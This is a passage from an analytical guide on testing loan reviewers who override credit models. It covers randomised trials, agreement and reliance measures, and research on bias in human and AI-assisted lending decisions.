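Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with five radiologists and 500 chest X-rays. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, radiologists tended to improve decisions in the same cases where they most improved the model's predictions. That link disappeared when the researchers weighted the mistakes so that only a probability above five in six called for treatment. Under that weighting, the radiologist's opinion made no difference to the best decision in 97% of the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most. A lender with few reviewers should therefore send them applicants near the cut-off whose files might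 contain strong evidence, even if the reviewers could improve the model's predictions more for other applicants.

### Randomising whether reviewers see the recommendation

A lender can also show reviewers the model's recommendation for only a random half of applications. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a lender can use this experiment to find out whether the recommendation reduces errors, even though nobody can count all the errors.

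Suppose each half contains 5,000 applicants. Reviewers who see the recommendation approve 3,100, of whom 2,980 repay and 120 default. Reviewers who don't see it approve 3,000, of whom 2,850 repay and 150 default. Nobody knows how many applicants in each half would repay if approved, but random assignment makes the number about the same. Reviewers who see the recommendation approve 130 more of these applicants, so they wrongly reject about 130 fewer. They also make 30 fewer bad loans. That is about 160 fewer mistakes, although the total number of mistakes in each half remains unknown.

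Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning in the trial of 1,891 bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Seeing the algorithm's recommendation did not significantly change judges' error rate. Judges agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in just over 75% when they had, so most of their agreement did not result from seeing it.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers could only estimate a range for its performance, but the range was narrow enough to be useful. For both missed court dates and new violent crimes, the algorithm alone would have made significantly more errors than the judges, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Angelova and colleagues found the opposite for most judges in their city, so a lender shouldn't assume that either result applies to its own model and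 staff.

Lenders have two advantages over courts here. First, a rejected applicant earns the lender nothing, whether or not that person would have repaid, so the lender can compare profits. In the example, the half with the recommendation earned $950,000 and the half without it earned $750,000. Second, many lenders already let a model make some decisions alone, so they can add a group decided by the model alone. Comparing that group's profit with the profit when reviewers are free to override would show whether overrides help overall. This is a more direct test than hiding the recommendation, which shows only whether the advice is useful to reviewers.

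Showing the recommendation to the reviewer must not affect the applicant's behaviour except through the lending decision. The analysis of the trial treated judges as choosing between only two kinds of release, but a bank reviewer who sees a poor score might approve a smaller loan, which could itself prevent a default. The lender should then count the whole change in profit as the effect of the recommendation, without claiming that reviewers became better at spotting bad borrowers. Reviewers may also apply what they learn from the recommendations they see to other files, which would make the two halves look more alike than they should.

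### Lending to a few of the rejected

The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the lender would otherwise reject. This does not require lenient reviewers or assumptions about what reviewers knew. Reviewers should record their decisions before the lender draws the sample, so that they cannot know which rejections it will reverse.

Suppose the lender approves 60 of the 120 high-side rejections and nine (15%) default. That suggests the reviewers were right, but the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 24%, which includes the break-even rate of 10%. If the lender made 500 such loans and the default rate stayed at 15%, the interval would narrow to between 12% and 18%. The lender would then have good evidence that these overrides save money, but it would have lost $125,000 on the loans.

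The lender could find out what the 12% default rate on low-side overrides means by approving a sample of applicants whom both the model and the reviewers rejected, and whose predicted PD was also 18%. If about 18% of them defaulted, the model was right about such applicants and the reviewers had picked out better ones. If only 12% defaulted, the reviewers had done no better than chance, and the lender should correct the model. At a default rate of 18%, the expected total loss on 200 of these loans would be $80,000.

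The lender can reduce the cost by sampling more heavily near the cut-off, where the results matter most. It might approve one in ten rejected applicants there and one in 100 far below it, then weight each loan to represent ten or 100 applicants. Offering smaller loans would also limit losses, but people may repay a small loan more reliably than the one they asked for, so the rejected applicants could look safer than they were.

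Borrowers can be harmed too, since a default can leave them with debts and a damaged credit record. The sample should exclude applicants who clearly can't afford the loan and those whose documents appear to be forged. It then provides no evidence about overrides made for those reasons, so the lender has to check them by finding out whether the income figures were right or the documents were forged.

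## What do consistency and reliance tests reveal about reviewers?

Lending to rejected applicants costs money, and the lender has to wait for the loans to mature. It can learn other things about its reviewers within weeks by controlling which files they see and when they see the model's recommendation. It can give the same file to several reviewers, or to one reviewer twice. It can also plant recommendations it knows are wrong, or ask for a judgement before showing the recommendation.

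### The same file on different desks

Harvard Business Review's *Noise* describes a customer who accidentally tested a global financial services firm's consistency by sending the same application to two of its offices. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but quoted very different prices, and the customer went to a competitor.

*How noisy is your company*, published in strategy+business, reports that an insurance company deliberately tested its underwriters by having them price identical policies. The median difference between two underwriters' prices was 55% of their average, as when one asks $7,250 and another $12,750. When senior executives in various industries were asked how much they expected expert judgements to vary, their median answer was 10%. Insurance prices leave more room for disagreement than a choice between approving and rejecting, so the 55% figure is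 a poor guide to how much lending decisions vary. But credit managers may overestimate their team's consistency just as badly.

Research on American bank examiners, who rate the safety of banks, suggests why reviewers disagree. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues found that examiners' decisions differed substantially from algorithmic benchmarks. A later version, *Weighted Noise*, breaks each rating into the issues behind it. Examiners treated even fairly objective issues as subjective and gave too much weight to the most subjective ones. A lender could look for the same pattern by asking reviewers to grade an applicant's income, debts and prospects separately before they decide. If reviewers agree on the grades but not on the decision, they are weighing the same facts differently.

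Raw agreement rates can mislead when overrides are rare. Suppose two reviewers see the same 100 files and each overrides the model on 10, but only one of those overrides is on the same file. They agree on 82 files, which is the number we would expect if each had picked 10 files to override at random.

| | Second reviewer overrides | Second reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer overrides | 1 | 9 | 10 |
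| First reviewer accepts | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 82 files, which sounds respectable. But if each had picked 10 files at random, they would both override 1% of the files on average (0.1 × 0.1) and both accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would also agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

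Here κ is (0.82 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0. If the reviewers shared six overrides, they would agree on 92% of files and κ would be 0.56. If they shared all ten, κ would be 1. An override report would show the same 10% rate for both reviewers in all three cases.

Both reviewers saw the same file, so private information can't explain their disagreement. One may still be choosing overrides well and the other almost at random, but the lender can't tell from kappa which is which. Kappa is also imprecise in a test this small. Two reviewers choosing at random would have three or more overrides in common about 6% of the time, which would give a kappa of at least 0.22.

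### The same file twice

Two reviewers may disagree because they have different standards, or because each judges differently from one day to the next. A lender can separate these two causes by putting some files back into each reviewer's queue a few weeks later, with the names changed so the reviewer doesn't recognise them. Andersson (2001), in *Expertise in Credit Granting*, notes that many older studies of lenders repeated cases in this way.

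Suppose reviewers disagree with one another on 18% of files. If each reverses only 2% of their own decisions when they review the same files again, their standards are stable but different, and the lender can resolve the disagreement by agreeing on a rule. If each reverses 16%, a new rule will probably do little, and the lender should look at passing influences such as the time of day, which seemed to affect the officers Baer and Schnall studied.

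Both tests leave out some of a reviewer's normal work. Loan officers in Andersson's experiment complained most often that they couldn't meet the client. A reviewer who is good at asking the right question on the telephone will look ordinary in a test that uses only paper files.

### Planting a wrong recommendation

To test whether reviewers notice errors, a lender needs recommendations that it knows are wrong. It can create one by copying an old file and adding an error that a careful reader could find. For example, the payslip shows a monthly income of $2,400, but the lender gives the model $24,000, and the model recommends approval. Old loans that defaulted are unsuitable for this test because a default doesn't prove that the model was wrong to recommend approval.

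The test also needs wrong rejections, and it needs plenty of files with sound recommendations so that a reviewer who overrides everything doesn't get full marks. The lender has to remove the planted files before anyone pays out a loan.

A planted error shows whether the reviewer accepted bad advice, but not whether the advice changed the reviewer's mind. So researchers usually ask for a judgement first, then show the advice and allow a revision, as in 20 of the 22 studies covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the first judgement already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice.

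Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore measure reliance only in cases of initial disagreement. They use two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when they were wrong and the advice is right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they were right and the advice is wrong.

Suppose a reviewer judges 200 test files and at first disagrees with the model on 40. The model is right on 25 of these and the reviewer is right on the other 15. After seeing the recommendations, the reviewer switches to the model's answer on 15 of the 25 files where the model is right (60%) and keeps their own answer on nine of the 15 where they are right (also 60%).

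Simpler measures give a different impression. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the system's advice, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts that advice. If the reviewer changes nothing on the other 160 files, the agreement fraction is 181/200, or about 90%, and the switch fraction is 21/40, or about 53%. The agreement fraction is high mostly because the reviewer already agreed with the model on those 160 files before seeing its recommendation.

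### Reading the two rates together

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw which words had influenced it.

| | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
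|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

People switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. These rates are almost equal, so people seem to have been stubborn rather than discerning. Schemmer and colleagues therefore seem too generous in taking the 71.9% of cases where people resisted wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it. With the highlighted words, the gap between the two switching rates grew to about eight percentage points, which is some evidence that the explanations helped.

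A lender should make the same subtraction. The reviewer with two rates of 60% switched to the model's recommendation in 60% of the cases where it was right and 40% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 20 points. A gap of zero would mean that the reviewer couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones, even if one of the two rates was high.

In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four points, but there was no sign that they helped participants tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. A lender whose model is usually right could get a similar improvement just by persuading reviewers to agree with it more often.

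None of these percentages is a good forecast for a credit department. Twenty of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* tested novices, and the studies did not all measure reliance the same way. The hotel-review participants also had little to contribute, since they were right only about 55% of the time on their own.

### Too many overrides, or the wrong ones

A reviewer who gets poor results may be overriding too often, too seldom, or in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to separate these problems by comparing actual decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best use of it.

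In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the model was right on 850 and disagreed with the loan officer on 190. Overriding it only in the 50 cases where the officer had solid evidence raised the number of correct decisions to 870, so combining the two could add at most 20.

Two hypothetical officers each make 852 correct decisions, 18 fewer than the best result. The first overrides the model in the right 50 cases but also in 28 others, where the officer is right in five and wrong in 23. The second overrides the model in the right number of cases, 50, but chooses them badly, and is right in 26 and wrong in 24.

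Guo and colleagues define reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. The ideal level here is 140 out of 190, or 74%. The officer with 78 overrides has a level of 59% and could not have done better at that level, because the extra overrides were no worse than any others still available. That officer's 18 lost decisions are therefore a reliance loss. The officer with 50 overrides has the ideal level of 74%, so that officer's 18 lost decisions are a discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell which cases to override. Guo and colleagues divide such losses by the possible gain, which gives 18/20, or 90%, for both officers.

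A manager could tell the officer with 78 overrides to make fewer, but that advice would not help the other officer, who needs to learn where the model tends to go wrong.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this over-reliance was why the AI's explanations hadn't helped. Guo and colleagues found that over-reliance lowered participants' performance very little, and that most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

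In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human judgements. The same was true of Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists. A lender should therefore estimate the possible gain from reviewers' judgements before blaming them for failing to achieve it.

It is difficult to estimate how far loan reviewers fall short of the best possible decisions, because nearly every file is unique. An algorithm that derives the best decision for each file from past results can memorise which borrowers defaulted. Reviewers then look worse than they are, because they are compared with a standard that uses outcomes they could not have known. Guo and colleagues address this by also grouping similar cases, which gives a more cautious estimate.

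In a reanalysed experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people did better when they gave a probability than a yes-or-no answer, and they did not convert their probabilities into answers consistently. A lender that records a reviewer's first judgement should therefore ask for a probability of default as well as a decision.

### Managers whom an algorithm could imitate

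If an algorithm can predict reviewers' decisions from recorded facts, the reviewers must be fairly consistent, because no algorithm can predict purely random inconsistency. The lender can learn this without having any file reviewed twice.

Harding and Vasconcelos seem to have found such reviewers, since their best algorithm matched over 95% of the bank managers' final ratings. The managers' changes were mostly towards higher risk, which Harding and Vasconcelos attribute to the bank's division of labour. The bank judged rating managers by how much risk they took on and loan officers by how many deals they made.

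There are reasons to doubt that the managers were so predictable. A simpler algorithm, a form of logistic regression, matched only 53.7% of the ratings, slightly worse than the 54.8% from assuming that managers never changed anything. Yet the best algorithm matched 94.6% even without the scorecard's rating. Its accuracy may have relied on identifying individual firms, because the same firms could appear in both the training and test data. Some had more than 50 ratings, and a figure such as total assets can identify a firm almost as well as its name. Or the managers may have followed complicated rules that the simpler method couldn't capture. The bank could check by training the algorithm on some customers and testing it on different ones.

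The evidence of differences between managers is also weak. The algorithm's errors were significantly larger than average for 14 of the 328 managers, at about 2.9 times the average. Harding and Vasconcelos conclude that a small number of managers caused most of the deviations. However, a test at the 5% level would pick out about 16 of 328 managers by chance. The test also measured how hard each manager was to predict, not how strict they were.

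Managers became easier to predict over time. With a separate algorithm for each year, prediction accuracy rose from 91.2% in 2010 to 96.4% in 2018. The scorecard may have improved, or managers may have come to rely on it more, but the data don't show which.

### Should the model absorb predictable overrides?

Suppose managers nearly always rate restaurants one grade riskier than the scorecard does. If restaurants default more often than other firms with the same scorecard rating, the managers have found a gap in the scorecard, and the bank should add industry as a factor. Otherwise, the managers are following a habit that drives away good customers. The bank may also have decided to limit its lending to restaurants for some other reason, in which case it should put that limit in a written rule instead of giving restaurants worse risk ratings. Managers don't have to make the same change by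 hand every time in any of these cases.

Harding and Vasconcelos suggest that the bank could rate loans faster and more cheaply without the managers, with very similar results. Similar results are desirable only if the managers' ratings were good, which the study did not test, partly because the data contained only 359 defaults.

With enough repayment data, a bank could split each override into the part that an algorithm can predict and the part it can't. If the predictable part helps forecast defaults, it belongs in the model. If the rest also helps, the managers know something that nobody has recorded, and the bank should keep them. Liu did something similar with Chinese loan officers and found that the unpredictable part of their decisions was related to profit. A bank that measured only how well an algorithm could imitate those officers would have dismissed that part as noise.

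An algorithm that imitates managers' ratings also keeps applying the rules of the period those ratings came from. One trained on ratings up to 2018 would have had no example of how managers respond to a pandemic.

### Consistently wrong

The main objection to consistency tests is that reviewers can agree and all be wrong. Andersson's experiment may be an example. In Sweden, 19 business students, 19 junior loan officers and 23 senior ones studied the same two applications from real small firms. Andersson knew from the firms' later histories that the first should have got the loan and the second should not. About 90% of the senior officers rejected the first firm, and they split evenly on the second. Only three senior officers were right about both firms, and ten were wrong about both.

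Two firms are too few to show that the officers were poor judges of risk. A firm can do well after a loan that looked unwise, so rejecting the first application may have been reasonable on the evidence in the file. But on consistency alone, the senior officers did much better on the first application than on the second, which shows why a high kappa does not prove that decisions are good.

Inconsistency still limits how good decisions can be. If only one decision on each file is right, two reviewers who disagree on 18% of files must be wrong on at least 9% on average, because one of them is wrong each time they disagree. The senior officers split evenly on the second firm, so half of them had to be wrong whatever happened to it. Disagreement does little harm when an applicant is close to break-even, since approving and rejecting are then worth about the same, but it can be expensive for other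 applicants' files.

For PD estimates, the relationship is exact:

average squared error = (shared error)² + (variation between reviewers)²

Suppose reviewers overestimate the PD of similar applicants by three percentage points on average, and their estimates vary around that average with a standard deviation of four points. The average squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, or a typical error of five points. If the reviewers became perfectly consistent but still overestimated by three points, the typical error would fall to three points. Averaging the estimates of two independent reviewers would reduce it to about 4.1. The lender needs repayment data to detect the shared error, but can start reducing the variation without it.

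### Which test to use, and what it costs

In Andersson's experiment, the median time to decide on a file ranged from about 6 to 12 minutes, depending on the group and the decision. The table uses the earlier figure of $20 for a full check of a file, and assumes that recording a first judgement adds $5 to a normal review. It leaves out the cost of preparing the files.

| Test | Failure it detects | Failure it can miss | Example and cost |
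|---|---|---|---|
| Same files to several reviewers | Different standards or erratic judgement | Mistakes that everyone makes | 10 reviewers, 100 files each: $20,000 |
| Same file twice to one reviewer | Judgement that changes from day to day | Mistakes the reviewer always makes | 10 reviewers, 50 repeats each: $10,000 |
| Planted wrong recommendations | Failure to notice errors visible in the file | Errors that nobody thought to plant | 100 planted files: $2,000 |
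| First judgement recorded | Switching too readily or too seldom | Whether a switch was right, if the answer is unknown | 1,000 ordinary files: $5,000 |

Planted files take little extra work because the lender can hide them in the normal workload, but it can't use many at once. If half the recommendations were wrong, as in the hotel-review experiment, reviewers would soon become suspicious. If one file in 50 is planted, reviewers have to process 5,000 files to encounter 100 planted errors.

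Having reviewers record a judgement before they see the model's recommendation takes extra time on every file, but only the files where they disagree with the model are informative. If they disagree on 15% of files, 1,000 files provide 150 useful cases. The extra step may also change how reviewers work, since people tend to stick to an answer once they have committed to it. A lender that normally shows the recommendation first should use the two-step process for a random share of files and compare the final decisions with those on the rest.

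All these tests can assess a team much sooner than an individual reviewer. If a reviewer catches six of ten planted errors, the 95% interval for that reviewer's true rate is about 31% to 83%. If the whole team catches 60 of 100, the interval is about 50% to 69%, or somewhat wider if a few reviewers account for most of the misses. Schemmer and colleagues needed 200 people and 3,200 judgements to measure each of their rates with a standard error of about three percentage points. Professionals are harder to recruit in such numbers, although Brock and De Haas, in *Discriminatory Lending*, recruited 334 Turkish loan officers to review several real applications each. A bank with only a dozen reviewers has to give each of them more files and spread the test over several months.

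## Do overrides treat groups of applicants differently?

A lender that gives the same file to several reviewers can also change the applicant's name on some of the copies. If reviewers approve the file more often under a man's name than under a woman's, the name caused the difference. Accuracy figures alone would not reveal this, because reviewers can choose overrides well on average and still favor some groups.

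Discretion can also correct unfairness in a model. Suppose a recent immigrant has a low score because her local credit history covers only eight months. One reviewer reads ten years of statements from her bank abroad and approves her. Another dismisses the statements because of the country they come from and rejects her. In the override log, the fair decision appears as a low-side override and the unfair one as agreement with the model.

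### Equal treatment can produce unequal rates

The lender with 10,000 applications approved 400 of the 4,000 applicants its model would have rejected. Suppose half of those 4,000 were born in the country and half are immigrants. Reviewers approve 15% of those who score near the cut-off and 5% of those who score far below it, wherever they were born. But 70% of the native-born applicants are near the cut-off, compared with 30% of the immigrants, whose shorter credit histories lower their scores.

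| | Approved near the cut-off | Approved far below it | Low-side override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born | 210 of 1,400 (15%) | 30 of 600 (5%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) |
| Immigrants | 90 of 600 (15%) | 70 of 1,400 (5%) | 160 of 2,000 (8%) |

The two groups' low-side override rates are 12% and 8%, although reviewers treat applicants with equal scores the same way. The rates differ because the groups' scores are distributed differently. The gap is about four times its standard error, so it is statistically significant, but a significance test can't identify its cause.

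Equal rates can be just as misleading. Reviewers might approve 13% of native-born applicants near the cut-off and 3% of those far below it, but 17% and 7% of immigrants in the same ranges. If 70% of the native-born applicants and 30% of the immigrants were near the cut-off, both groups would have an overall approval rate of 10%. A manager who looked only at the totals would miss a difference of four percentage points in both score ranges.

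As with the senior and junior underwriters, the lender should compare rates within score bands, and the bands need to be narrow. If a band runs from 600 to 640 and most of the immigrants in it score below 610, reviewers who follow the scores closely will still appear to favour the native-born.

### What the score can hide

Comparing applicants with equal scores (conditioning on the score) is a fair test only if the score is equally informative for both groups. Suppose native-born and immigrant applicants in a band just below the cut-off both have an average PD of 14%. The native-born applicants have long credit histories, so the model can estimate their risk precisely, and all of those in the band have a PD close to 14%. The model has much less data on the immigrants. Half of those in the band have a PD of 6% and half have a PD of 22%, but they all get the same score.

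If reviewers approve 15% of each group, the comparison finds no difference. But with a break-even PD of 10%, the lender should approve none of these native-born applicants and half of the immigrants. Even if every immigrant the reviewers approved was a good risk, they would have turned away creditworthy applicants who make up another 35% of the immigrant group. A higher override rate for immigrants could look like favouritism when it is correcting a weakness in the score.

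Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that American credit scores have this weakness. They linked the credit records of 50 million people to data on their mortgages and backgrounds. To include people who couldn't get a mortgage, they checked whether those people later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. If the score correctly ranked 80% of pairs of other applicants, it would correctly rank only 73% or 74% of pairs of minority or low-income applicants.

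Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and tried machine learning on hundreds of facts from credit reports, but the difference in accuracy barely changed. Roughly half of it came from the contents of the credit files, including how few loans or years of history they covered. An algorithm can't recover information that nobody recorded, but a reviewer can sometimes get it, for example by asking for proof of rent payments. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone reduced the gaps in approval rates by up to half.

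### Who benefits when mortgage lenders override?

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examines nearly nine million American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders had run each one through an automated underwriting system belonging to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, the government-backed bodies that buy or insure most of the country's mortgages. These systems do not use race or neighbourhood. They recommend a decision, but the lender's underwriter makes the final one.

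Lenders rejected 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The table shows how this gap, in percentage points, shrinks as the applicants compared become more similar.

| Applicants compared | Black–White gap | Hispanic–White gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Also similar credit score, debts, income, loan, lender and location | 2.0 | 1.0 |

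Much of the fall from 4.3 points to 2 probably reflects overlays, which are extra rules that lenders add, such as a higher minimum credit score. A lender may apply such a rule to everyone but will still reject Black applicants more often if their scores are lower on average. These policy overrides can be unfair if the rule isn't needed, and Bhutta and colleagues question whether strict overlays make sense when the government carries most of the credit risk.

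The remaining gap appeared in both kinds of override. Lenders were more likely to reject a minority applicant whom the system had approved, and more likely to approve a White applicant whom it had not. A well-known study from the early 1990s found an unexplained gap of about eight points for Black and Hispanic applicants, so lenders seem to have become much fairer. But a gap of two points is not trivial when lenders reject only 8% of White applicants.

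Bhutta and colleagues argue that some of the gap reflects risks that underwriters could see but the researchers could not, such as a lack of savings. They used the automated systems to test this. Among applicants who looked alike in the researchers' data, Black applicants were 1.5 percentage points less likely than White applicants to get an automated approval. The systems ignore race, so the difference must come from other information. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the difference was close to zero, so hidden risk is a weaker explanation for their extra rejections.

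The researchers also compared the 100 largest lenders. Those that were stricter with White applicants had larger unexplained gaps for minorities, while the least strict had almost none. This fits the hidden-risk explanation, since a strict lender would turn away more people with few savings. However, underwriters who look harder for reasons to reject also have more opportunities to treat people unequally. The strict lenders' loans performed better than their recorded features predicted, which suggests they were responding to real risks, but both explanations could be true. The gaps also varied widely around the average, with estimates of four points or more for at least ten lenders.

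Some unequal treatment could happen before the model makes a recommendation. Lenders often said they made the extra rejections because they could not verify information or the application was incomplete. An applicant who gets less help from a loan officer may end up with a worse file. Bhutta and colleagues cite a finding by Frame and colleagues that minority applicants were more likely to complete an application when they had a minority loan officer. However, a survey of borrowers gave no clear sign that lenders understated minority applicants' incomes.

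The study also compares people with similar credit scores, so it can't detect the harm that Blattner and Nelson describe. Bhutta and colleagues explicitly set that problem aside. Their two-point gap is an estimate of how differently lenders treat applicants who look the same on paper. That is a narrower question than whether the whole process is fair.

### The same loan under a different name

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden risk because the researcher can change the applicant's group and nothing else. Jung (2025), in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, showed 720 Egyptian microfinance officers real applications from small businesses, with a man's or a woman's name randomly assigned to each application. All the loans had been approved, and 60% of the borrowers had repaid. Officers earned money for approving loans that had been repaid and rejecting those that had defaulted, and lost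 money for mistakes.

Officers who received no training or extra pay approved 75.2% of applications with a man's name and 70.8% of the same applications with a woman's. The gap came from loans that later defaulted, of which officers approved about 76% when the name was male and 66% when it was female. Approval rates for repaid loans did not differ significantly. Jung concludes that the officers were generous to weak male applicants rather than harsh to good female ones. The sample contained no applications that lenders had originally rejected, so the study can't show how officers treat women whom a lender would normally turn down.

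Doubling the rewards and penalties eliminated the gap, but telling officers their results on a test of unconscious bias had no significant effect. Agarwal and Ben-David found that paying officers for loan volume made them ignore bad news about applicants. Jung's result suggests that paying for correct decisions can have the opposite effect, at least when officers judge past loans whose outcomes are already known.

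In a second round, some officers received advice from a chatbot. Jung fixed the advice beforehand so that it was the same for both names and right 80% of the time. In each set of ten loans, the chatbot recommended approving all six that had been repaid and two of the four that had defaulted. One group of officers could only read the advice and two reasons for it. Another could also ask follow-up questions, which the chatbot answered using OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

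Officers who received advice made more correct decisions than those who didn't, whether they could only read it or could also question a chatbot. But when the advice was to approve a loan that had defaulted, the officers who could ask questions were more inclined to follow it for men. The gap between how often they followed this bad advice for male and female names was 11.3 percentage points larger than the gap among officers who could only read it. They also questioned the chatbot more often about these loans when the name was female. There was no such pattern when the advice was correct.

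These officers were more likely to reject women than men whom the AI had recommended. Their overrides for women were correct, because the loans had defaulted. The bias was in the overrides they failed to make for men. An override log would still make the officers look harsh towards women. If a lender responded by telling them to override less for women, it would equalise the rates by making more bad loans.

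The finding needs replication because it depends on two loans in each set of ten, and officers asked questions about only 2.3 loans per set on average. The effect was also strongest among officers with a university education or previous experience with AI, which Jung had no obvious reason to expect. One possible explanation is that a conversation gives people more chances to find reasons for what they already wanted to do.

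Jung reports that Brock and De Haas found a different pattern among Turkish loan officers. The officers approved men and women equally but demanded different collateral from women than from men. A bank that tracks only approvals and rejections would miss that kind of bias.

### Bias that experience can correct

Reviewers may favour a group because they like its members more or because they believe its members are more likely to repay. Evidence can correct a false belief, but it won't necessarily change a preference. *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates preference from belief using repeat applications at a microlending platform and a statistical model of how evaluators update their beliefs as they see who repays.

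The evaluators showed both kinds of bias, and both favoured women. The bias due to beliefs shrank as evaluators learned from repayments. In simulations, removing either kind made approvals fairer and raised profits, because the platform approved more men who would repay. These estimates depend on how accurately the model describes evaluators' beliefs, which nobody observed directly.

Jung's results hint at similar learning. The approval gap was 7.3 points among less experienced officers and 1.8 points among more experienced ones, but the difference between these gaps was not statistically significant. In Egypt the bias favoured men, so a lender can't assume which group its own reviewers will favour.

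Hu and colleagues also trained machine-learning models on the evaluators' decisions. The models showed the same bias, though generally in a weaker form. Harding and Vasconcelos suggested replacing reviewers of corporate ratings with an algorithm trained to imitate them, but a bank that did this might automate its reviewers' favouritism. Hu and colleagues recommend using a model for repeat borrowers and human evaluators for new ones, provided the platform first reduces the evaluators' bias.

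### Overseeing an AI that discriminates

Regulators often hope that human reviewers will stop a biased model from doing harm. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

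The applicants were 528 people who had taken part in two tasks. In the lending task, each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender. In the hiring task, they added up numbers. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. Their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

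A third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning had little apparent effect, since the professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

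This happened even though the professionals did not follow either AI closely. When the AI strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion. The professionals followed the advice too little to gain much from its accuracy, but enough that its bias affected their choices.

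Their own preferences mattered too. For instance, people who had said beforehand that they preferred men were more likely to choose men. Neither AI changed the strength of this link much compared with having no AI.

The professionals had money at stake, and the generic AI was the more accurate of the two on the data used to build it, so some may have knowingly accepted discrimination for higher pay. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The experiment is less informative about how often bank staff would catch a biased model on the job. Returning money in a game differs from repaying a loan, and the professionals had only six facts and a grade, with no documents to check or applicants to telephone, which left them little basis for an override except personal preference.

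### Should people decide the uncertain cases?

McLaughlin and Spiess propose giving no recommendation in uncertain cases, which would leave a person to decide those cases alone. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) call this selective abstention and argue against it. They prefer selective friction, in which the reviewer sees every prediction and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones.

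One concern about selective abstention is that models tend to be less certain about people from groups with little past data. These applicants would more often wait for a manual review and depend on the judgement of whichever officer handled the file. Two people equally likely to repay could go through different processes because the model's data included fewer borrowers like one of them.

Manual review gives immigrants a chance of approval if the model would otherwise have rejected them automatically, but it only adds a delay and a risk of rejection if the model would have approved them. A lender should therefore count both groups before deciding whether sending immigrants to manual review is fair.

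The definition of uncertainty matters as well. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy, which for a PD of p is

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is sure of the outcome and reaches its maximum of 1 at a PD of 50%. It is a useful guide to which cases need review when a model predicts the likelier outcome, but not when a lender has a break-even PD of 10%. The nurse's PD of 12% has an entropy of 0.53, and a PD of 40% has an entropy of 0.97. If the lender sent every case with entropy above 0.9 to a reviewer, it would include the applicant at 40%, who needs extraordinary evidence to justify approval, and leave out the nurse, whose letter could change the decision. Distance from the cut-off would be a better guide, along with a measure of how little data the PD is based on.

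Sargeant and colleagues defend showing uncertain predictions partly because even a doubtful prediction contains information. That information helps a reviewer who weighs it correctly, but the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did worse when they saw uncertain predictions, so withholding them may sometimes lead to better decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues for the flag mainly on the basis of British equality law and leaves open whether flags improve decisions in practice.

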